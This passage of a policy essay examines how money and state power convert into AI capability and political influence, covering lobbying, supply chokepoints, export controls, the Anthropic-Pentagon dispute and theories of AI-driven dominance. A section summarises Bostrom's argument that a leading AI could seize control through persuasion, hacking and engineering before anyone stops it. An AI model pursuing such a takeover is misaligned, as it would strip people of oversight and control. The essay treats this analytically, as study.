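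Lack of money was not the main obstacle to political influence. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races was less than 0.5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly every statewide race.

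### From seats to laws

A donor can't enforce a bargain with a politician who has already won. After Leading the Future advertised for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, he supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Such advertising also doesn't create much of a mandate for lighter AI rules, because voters may back a candidate for other reasons. According to Fortune, the ads that AI and crypto groups ran in the Illinois primaries in March mostly promised to fight Trump and only occasionally mentioned the groups' industries.

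Money should be more useful for blocking a federal law than for passing one. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so an opponent has to win at only one stage. This helps developers that want to avoid federal regulation, but it works against them when they seek pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, because that also requires an act of Congress. Until one passes, the states can keep legislating.

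The AI industry's attempts to get a federal law overriding state AI laws have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and by November Republicans were trying again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed making the act's rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive (both reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

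The executive branch has been more helpful to the AI industry. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

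Colorado is the clearest case of companies getting the weaker rules they wanted, but the lawsuits may not have been decisive. The state had already postponed the original law in 2025 because its politicians doubted that it would work. Lobbying failed in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. In New York, the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

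On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. These terms seem good for companies that dislike regulation, but the White House may have offered them without any lobbying, because it had been asking for a "minimally burdensome" national standard since March.

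### Dependence and chokepoints

Abroad, developers have fewer politicians to fund but may have customers who can't easily do without them. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how such dependence becomes power. A state that can stop trading with another has influence over it, even while trade continues normally, if the other state would lose more and take longer to adjust. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2 percent of Germany's imports. Hirschman added that exporters who depend on such trade will press their own government to stay on good terms with the buyer, so the buyer may not need to make open threats.

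The time needed to find a replacement matters as much as the size of the loss. Suppose a country's hospitals use a foreign AI model, and losing it would cost $100 million a month until a substitute works. The developer's home government demands the repeal of a tax worth $300 million to the country. The cost of refusing is:

Substitute ready in 6 months: 6 × $100 million = $600 million

Substitute ready in 1 month: 1 × $100 million = $100 million

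On these figures, the country should give way in the first case and refuse in the second, although the model is equally useful in both.

Hirschman looked mainly at trade between pairs of countries, while Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) looks at networks, such as those that carry payments and data. Networks tend to develop a few central hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny its adversaries access or gather information from what passes through. Farrell and Newman call these the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect.

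One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure, and three years later Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. Other sanctions were cutting Iran's oil sales at the same time, so the SWIFT cutoff alone doesn't explain the agreement.

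A cloud company that runs AI models for foreign ministries could give its home government both kinds of power, since the government might order it to stop the service or to hand over data. The harm from losing one supplier depends on how many others there are. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the same sum of squared shares that Hughes and Long used for navies, but with market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

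| Part of the AI supply chain | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |

By this measure, a customer who loses one model can find another, whereas a chipmaker that can't buy the right machines has no alternative. But an index based on firms understates a state's power to cut off supply. If ten companies each have 10 percent of a market, the index is 10 × 10², or 1,000. If seven of them are in one country and its government orders all seven to drop a customer, they act as one supplier with 70 percent, and the index becomes 70² + 3 × 10², or 5,200. A foreign government should therefore count the countries that could cut it off as well as the companies.

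### When suppliers cut off a service

Several disputes in 2024 and 2025 show what happens when a supplier withdraws a digital service or somebody threatens to. Only two directly involved AI, so the others are precedents.

| User and date | What the supplier cut, or might have cut | What those behind it wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in China, 2024 | OpenAI blocked access to its models | To enforce its regional limits, with no concession demanded | Chinese AI companies offered to take over the customers |
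| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | His Microsoft email account, after US sanctions | An end to the court's cases against Israeli leaders | Judges left the arrest warrants in force |
| Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, 2025 | Microsoft email and office software, after EU sanctions | Less income for Russia, whose state oil company part-owns Nayara | Nayara went to court and got the service back within days |
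| An Israeli military intelligence unit, 2025 | Some Microsoft cloud storage and AI services | An end to mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's systems | The unit reportedly moved its data elsewhere |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Starlink satellite internet, according to Reuters | A deal on Ukrainian minerals | Ukraine signed a deal two months later |

Microsoft denies that it stopped serving the International Criminal Court as an institution, but later in 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. The threat had not secured the release of anyone it was meant to protect, and it gave an important customer a reason to leave.

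In the Israeli case, Microsoft got what it demanded in the narrow sense, because it could enforce its terms on its own servers. It could not stop the unit from doing the same work with another supplier. In Dahl's terms, the scope of Microsoft's influence included where the unit stored and analysed its data, but not whether the surveillance continued.

Ukraine is the only case in the table in which a government made a concession that somebody had linked to a service. Its soldiers relied on Starlink and had no equivalent replacement, which fits Hirschman's argument. But Musk denied that there had been a threat, and Ukraine also needed American weapons and intelligence, so it had reason to sign regardless of what happened to its internet access. No government is publicly known to have changed its policy only because a supplier threatened to withdraw an AI model, though, as with hacking, a government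 that gave way would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

These threats also hurt the supplier's business. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would stop serving majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they were based, and expected to lose revenue as a result. Microsoft, worried about its European customers, promised that year to fight in court any order to suspend its services in Europe. A home government may therefore have to overcome its own company's resistance before it can pressure anyone else. Farrell and Newman similarly argue that a state can exert pressure through a hub only if its laws and institutions let it direct the firms that run the hub.

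### How substitutes weaken the lever

A customer can protect itself by running a model with published weights, which no supplier can switch off, though moving to one takes some work. The best of these models have trailed the frontier by only a few months, a lag that matters for some uses but not for most office work.

Some governments have paid for models of their own. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are open to inspection. It is far less capable than the best commercial models, but a national model doesn't have to match them to be useful in a dispute. If the hospitals in the earlier example could switch to it within a month, the government could refuse the foreign demand. Preparing a backup is like buying insurance, and the country benefits from it even if nobody ever makes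 a threat.

A national model can also move a country's dependence to another part of the supply chain. Switzerland trained Apertus on American-designed Nvidia chips, and a country that runs its own models still needs replacement chips every few years. But chips already in a data centre keep working when a supplier stops selling new ones, so the government has years to find an alternative, rather than the hours it might have if a cloud service stopped.

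Substitutes for the newest AI models help least where being a few months behind is dangerous. Hospitals can book appointments with last year's model, but a national agency defending its networks against hackers who use the newest models may need those models too. The agency would then find it harder to resist a threat to cut off its access, particularly if the government of the supplier's home country could stop every developer with a comparable model from supplying it.

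## What money and state power can buy in frontier AI

Money can buy access to someone else's model, a copy that the buyer can run and change, or a company that can develop frontier models. An agency that can't risk losing access to a supplier's model may want one of its own. Governments can also subsidise developers, withhold chips and contracts from them, or ban them from selling a model in the country.

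### Access, copies and developers

Buying access to a model is the cheapest option and takes minutes to arrange, but the owner sets the terms. Having a copy of the model gives the buyer more lasting command of it. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the local technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba had published. They avoided the cost of training a large model from scratch, but anyone who works this way has to wait for someone else to publish a better base model.

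Developers can also copy a model without being given it by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. If the accusation is right, the developers paid only for subscriptions and got something close to a copy of Claude, though it will always trail the original.

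Building a frontier developer costs far more. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion over several years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the development cost of several leading models, research staff 29 to 49 percent and energy only 2 to 6 percent.

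A small share of the cost can still cause most of the delay. A developer can order chips, put up a building, arrange power and hire staff at the same time, so the wait depends on whichever takes longest:

time to a new model = longest of (chips, building, power, staff) + training and testing

Suppose a developer needs 12 months to get chips, 18 to construct the building, 48 to connect to the grid and 9 to hire staff, and starts all four at the same time. Training and testing then take another 6 months, so the model is ready after 48 + 6 = 54 months. Paying double to get the chips in half the time would not make the model ready any sooner. If the developer installs its own gas turbines within 18 months instead of waiting for the grid, the total falls to 18 + 6 = 24 months.

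### Where money waits

Memory is one of the scarcest parts of an AI chip. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory for the same amount of data, so the AI boom also caused a shortage of memory for phones and laptops. In October 2025 SK Hynix said that customers had already taken essentially all of its output for 2026.

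A new memory factory takes years to build. Until it opens, a rich buyer can get a larger share of the supply by outbidding others, but higher bids can't increase the total supply much.

Electricity can take even longer to secure. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, warned that large new data centres might wait up to seven years for a connection. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he could end up with chips in storage because he had nowhere to plug them in. Companies can avoid the wait for the grid by generating power on site with gas turbines, but turbine manufacturers also have long order backlogs.

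The quickest way around these delays is to rent computing capacity from a company that already has it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company tends to order too little computing capacity and buy more at short notice when it needs it. This avoids paying for idle chips but leads to expensive short-term contracts like those of the third quarter.

### Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Gulf funds

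Four kinds of buyer have tried to use money to reach the frontier of AI since 2023. Their spending figures are not directly comparable, because Meta's figure includes data centres for advertising and social media.

| Buyer | Money | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, and $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI | 12 months from Llama 4 to Muse Spark | Closer to the leaders, but not ahead |
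| xAI | More than $40 billion raised by January 2026 | About 28 months from its founding to Grok 4 | A brief lead on several tests in 2025 |
| Mistral | About €2.8 billion raised by September 2025 | 32 months from its founding to Mistral Large 3 | Useful open models, behind the frontier |
| Gulf funds | Billions of dollars for stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and more for data centres | 6 months from the announcement of chip deals to the first large licences | Shares and computing, but no frontier model of their own |

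Meta already had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why the model disappointed developers. Two months later Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. It also offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. Muse Spark, the first model developed under Wang, followed in April 2026. The new staff probably helped, but Meta was also spending much more on chips, so it's unclear how much of the recovery was due to them.

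Elon Musk's xAI was the fastest of the four. It says it set up the first 100,000 chips at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. It reused an old factory and ran gas turbines on the site, which led residents to complain about pollution.

In 2026 SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, rented all of this first data centre to Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO* describes more than 220,000 chips and over 300 megawatts. The companies' agreements cover up to $120.5 billion of spending through 2029, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent each month on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

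xAI's money had therefore bought something of lasting value, but a competitor was willing to pay a great deal for it. This doesn't prove that xAI had failed to make good use of the chips, since it had built a larger data centre nearby. Musk himself called Anthropic's models "great products".

The rental also gives Musk some influence over a competitor. After the first months of 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and Musk has said he would do so if Anthropic did something "really terrible for the world". But he would lose one of his largest customers, and Anthropic could lease from others, so the strength of his threat depends on how scarce computing capacity is.

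Mistral, a French developer, had raised about as much in total as Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX for one month. It trained Mistral Large 3 on about 3,000 Nvidia chips and published the weights. This was an efficient result for so little money, but it suggests that a few billion euros buy a useful alternative rather than a place at the frontier.

The Gulf funds had plenty of money but needed permission from Washington to import chips. In May 2025 the United States announced large AI deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In November it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The funds' minority stakes in American developers, like the shares Anthropic sold to the public, give their holders little command of the models.

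### Subsidies, contracts and market rules

Governments that want a domestic developer usually begin with subsidies. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to support AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The data centre Anthropic rents in Memphis has more than twice as many chips. Public money on this scale can supply researchers and smaller companies with computing power, but it can't match what private investors give the leading developers.

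A procurement contract is small relative to a leading developer's revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Spread evenly over two years, each contract is worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A government's influence as a customer comes more from the security clearances it grants and the contractors who follow its choices than from the money it spends.

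Market-access rules can bind developers that sell nothing to the government. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models and adopt a copyright policy, among other things. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it entirely.

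The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The preceding year matters for a company that grows quickly. On Anthropic's revenue for 2025, the largest possible fine in 2026 was:

0.03 × $4.59 billion ≈ $138 million

Anthropic now earns that much in less than a day. A fine in 2027 could be many times larger, and losing the European market would cost even more.

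The Commission can change how a model reaches Europeans, and perhaps how its developer tests it everywhere, but it can't require a developer to offer the model in Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4 excluded users based in the EU, and the company declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. The Commission's powers are too new for their effects to be clear, and developers that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

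### What chip controls have denied China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. The country and its allies also block exports of the machines and memory that Chinese companies would need to make equivalent chips.

Export controls have worked best against China's chip manufacturing. The Dutch company ASML has never shipped its most advanced chip-printing machines to China. In June 2025 a US official estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. That is fewer than the number of Nvidia chips in the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents. The official had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and some outside analysts gave much higher estimates because Huawei had stockpiled parts made in Taiwan.

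US export controls on chips have not stopped China from developing capable models. DeepSeek trained the model behind its success in January 2025 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese companies can also rent computing abroad, and some buy smuggled chips. CNAS estimated the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

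Chip controls therefore seem to limit how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are. A company with half the chips can still train a strong model if it uses them for little else, but that leaves fewer for serving customers or trying out new ideas. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. His statement is useful evidence because he had no reason to flatter American policy, though he did have a reason to want the ban lifted.

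No one knows what China would have achieved without the controls, and the policy has also changed direction. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than China could legally buy before, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. But the sales also needed the Chinese government's consent, and officials there held up purchases, apparently to protect the market for domestic chips.

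### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Export controls deny a rival something. The Pentagon instead wanted a domestic company to supply a model on the military's terms, which is closer to compellence. Much of the evidence comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

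American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon began using a special version in March 2025 and signed a $200 million agreement with Anthropic in July. The agreement allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

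That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to the military's GenAI.mil service. The department demanded the right to put the model to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

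On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct companies' output for national defence. The department was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

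Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal decisions followed on 3 March.

In the following weeks, the government did not act as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new cybersecurity model, Mythos. The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

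### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The first, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition of an adversary, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. According to Mondaq, Anthropic won four of the five claims, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban all commercial dealings with the company.

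The second law, section 4713 of title 41, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had refused to suspend this designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military supply during a war.

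On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as a way of manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about the other law. But the majority disagreed with her about free speech, finding that the department had acted because of the contract, not Anthropic's views on AI safety.

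The judges also saw different dangers in the technology. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't access or alter a model once the military has it. The appeals court was concerned with what Anthropic might build in beforehand. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Both points are true of current AI. A customer with its own copy is safe from a remote shutdown but still depends on the developer for the next version.

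Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deliberately deceptive, like the words around it, and that the majority had let the government blacklist any contractor whose terms it dislikes. National Law Review raises the same concern, because even an ordinary software company can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. If those abilities count as a supply-chain risk, the government could exclude almost any supplier.

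Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to the request because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

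### What neither side could get

The department did not get Claude on its own terms, even though it had threatened Anthropic with a loss far greater than the contract. The company feared that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers asked what the designation meant for them. Anthropic still kept both restrictions. In Dahl's terms, the department's influence on that decision had a weight of about zero, although the same threats may have made other developers more willing to accept its terms.

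Anthropic could not keep its military business on its own terms either. On 20 November Michael said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company refused to allow battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two uses in the court record. The quality of Anthropic's models gave it little bargaining power, because the department could turn to other developers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

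Anthropic withstood the loss because Lin's injunction soon limited the wider ban and private demand was growing quickly. A developer that depended on defence contracts might have conceded. The department also had alternatives, so each side could manage without the other.

AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier should not become embedded in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. This is a good reason to insist on different terms or choose another supplier, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do either. Hegseth had also tried to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military, and AFPI's argument is a weaker reason for that.

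### Whether conversion is easier into AI or out of it

Most companies and governments that only need to use a model can buy access at once, but turning that access into profit or better administration may take years of reorganisation. Becoming a frontier developer is much harder than buying access. xAI needed tens of billions of dollars and more than two years to do it, and Meta fell behind despite having money, chips and staff.

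A company already at the frontier can turn its AI into money more easily, and much more reliably, than into political influence. Anthropic, for example, did not secure two clauses in a military contract despite Claude's quality.

States find it easier to keep AI from others than to direct it themselves. The United States has limited China's access to chips and ended most of Anthropic's military business, both by forbidding transactions it could police. To get a model built and supplied on its own terms, a government needs the cooperation of engineers and of a company that can refuse. If one company refuses, a government that hosts several competing developers can ask another. Most governments host none, and they depend on foreign companies for models and on foreign governments for chips.

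## Whether more capable AI would convert more easily

Most of the steps from having AI to changing what somebody does still need skilled people. The strongest reason to expect conversion to get easier is that AI could do this work itself. Owners of oil or warheads have to find skilled people to make use of them, and a badly run government may waste both. A sufficiently capable AI system could plan a campaign, negotiate the contracts, design the equipment and administer the result. Baldwin counted skill as a separate resource, so AI would be unusual in supplying both the resource and the skill to use it. Art and Waltz gave no reason of this kind for their claim about force.

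Pruet and colleagues suggest that a lead in AI may extend across many tasks, because models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. The first developer to reach one important level of ability may therefore be the first to reach several.

They also explain how a modest lead in planning could suddenly matter. Some moves in war or logistics look attractive until a planner considers enough of the later steps. Suppose a trap is visible only to someone who looks at least 12 moves ahead. If one side can look 14 moves ahead and the other 10, the first can set the trap and the second will walk into it. If they improve to 20 and 16 moves, the gap is the same but both can see the trap, so the leader would need a deeper one, which may not exist.

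### A decisive lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an advantage decisive if it is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes this definition. Bostrom's argument has four main premises: one project gets ahead, its AI improves too fast for others to catch up, the AI can turn that lead into control through strategy, persuasion, hacking and engineering, and nobody stops it in time.

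The argument depends most on the speed of improvement. If capability doubles every T months, a lead of L months makes the leader's AI 2^(L/T) times as capable as its rival's. For a six-month lead:

Doubling every 12 months: 2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4 times

Doubling every month: 2^6 = 64 times

A leader 1.4 times as capable as its rivals has little time to do anything irreversible before they reach the same level. But even a 64-fold lead in AI does not immediately give the leader an advantage in weapons or industry.

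### A century of research in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) tries to show how a lead in AI could become a lead in technology. The argument is:

1. The amount of research AI can do is growing at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability costs about a tenth as much each year and developers have about 2.5 times as much computing power. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent.
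2. AI will probably match the combined research effort of humans within twenty years.
3. AI research effort will then keep growing at least fivefold a year for a decade, or about ten-million-fold in total.
4. This is far more than the roughly 600-fold increase in total research effort needed to fit a century of technological progress into ten years.

The leader could then secure scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value, or build an army that needs few human soldiers.

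The fourth premise carries the argument, because it assumes that thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that cognitive work accounts for about 70 percent of research, and physical labour and equipment for the rest. They also assume that more of one can always compensate for less of the other. If experiments instead hold research back as testing and approval hold back software, the earlier bottleneck formula applies. With no increase in laboratories or physical labour, the two assumptions give very different increases in total research effort:

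Thinking can replace experiments: 10,000,000^0.7 ≈ 79,000 times

Experiments are a bottleneck: 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10,000,000) ≈ 3.3 times

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a model in which research increasingly has to wait for experiments that can't run at the same time. In this model, progress only just reaches the required speed, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

They reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. Fast progress in mathematics and computing could also raise the average across fields, even if medicine hardly advanced. These are good reasons to expect faster research overall, but a high average does not help a navy that needs one particular sensor to work at sea.

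### Robots that build robots

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids the dispute about research by assuming no new science. He asks what would happen if we had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that AGI could also control robots and that robots are cheap to make. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks.

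An economy with such robots could reinvest its output in more of them, as in the earlier case for explosive growth. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to estimate how fast such an economy would grow. Physical output could double roughly every year, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumption. Growth would be slower at the start because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Overall production would then take several years to double, and electricity generation about four.

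This argument holds only if machines can do nearly every step of industrial production, and Binder says that current AI is not close to AGI. But he argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is convincing if people can learn the remaining task quickly, but less so if it requires a rare skill or the approval of an official who may refuse.

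Binder expects regulation to delay this growth but not prevent it, because some country would allow the robots and become much richer. He may be right, but that country need not be the one with the best AI. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still become industrially dominant.

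### One country outgrowing the rest

A leading country might also come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Forethought, a research organisation, starts from the idea that growth could accelerate as an economy gets larger, because more output would pay for more AI and robots. It uses the formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose country A starts with an output of 2 and country B with 1:

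| kt | A's output | B's output | A's output relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 times |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 times |

Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, A would stay twice as large.

The formula treats each country as a closed economy. If the others trade with one another, they grow as a single bloc, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share above half, as the industrial revolution greatly raised Britain's. The leader would also have to accept a temporary loss from cutting trade, because no country makes everything its industries need.

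The argument depends on the leader being able to stop others from copying its technology. Forethought doubts this. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by helping, say, a German manufacturer build robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the manufacturer might keep most of the gain. Blocking such sales would take a large and well-coordinated government effort. Forethought considers such an effort most likely if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries.

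A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, commenting on the forum LessWrong, argues that leaks would become rarer once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets. This might protect research inside a company, but not a robot that a foreign buyer can take apart or a model whose answers competitors can use for training.

### People whose work is no longer needed

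*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that most people could lose influence even if no country or company took control. Economies and states serve people partly because they need human work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The paper expects competition to push companies and governments to replace that work with AI. People would then have less income to spend, and withholding their work would have less effect. Companies that profit from the change could use their money to shape laws and opinion. Losing influence in one of these areas would make it harder to regain in the others.

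The argument rests on the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need people's work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens. Researchers disagree about Ross's findings on how much oil weakens democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. A state's dependence on its citizens therefore seems to matter, but so do the laws and elections already in place when the money arrives.

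Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise, and that expectation could cause a political upheaval before AI does. American voters' hostility to AI in 2026 supports this point. But opposition doesn't always succeed, and a strike is much weaker once the employer can replace the strikers. People would have to secure legal protections while others still need their work.

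### How long adoption takes

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, with large effects spread over a long time. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI to lag decades behind what it can do, because there is a limit to how fast institutions and regulators can change.

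Their forecast depends on this speed limit holding as AI improves. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep following the pattern of earlier technologies. Binder thinks AGI would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, because an employer could give it a job without redesigning the workplace.

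More capable AI would probably speed adoption more in some jobs than in others. A company could give an AI system a bookkeeper's tasks within days if the system could learn the company's records by itself. A hospital that wanted AI to prescribe drugs without a doctor would still need a regulator's approval and an insurer willing to cover mistakes. A more capable system might get both sooner, but it would need a record of safe use, which takes time to build.

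### Whose consent AI can replace

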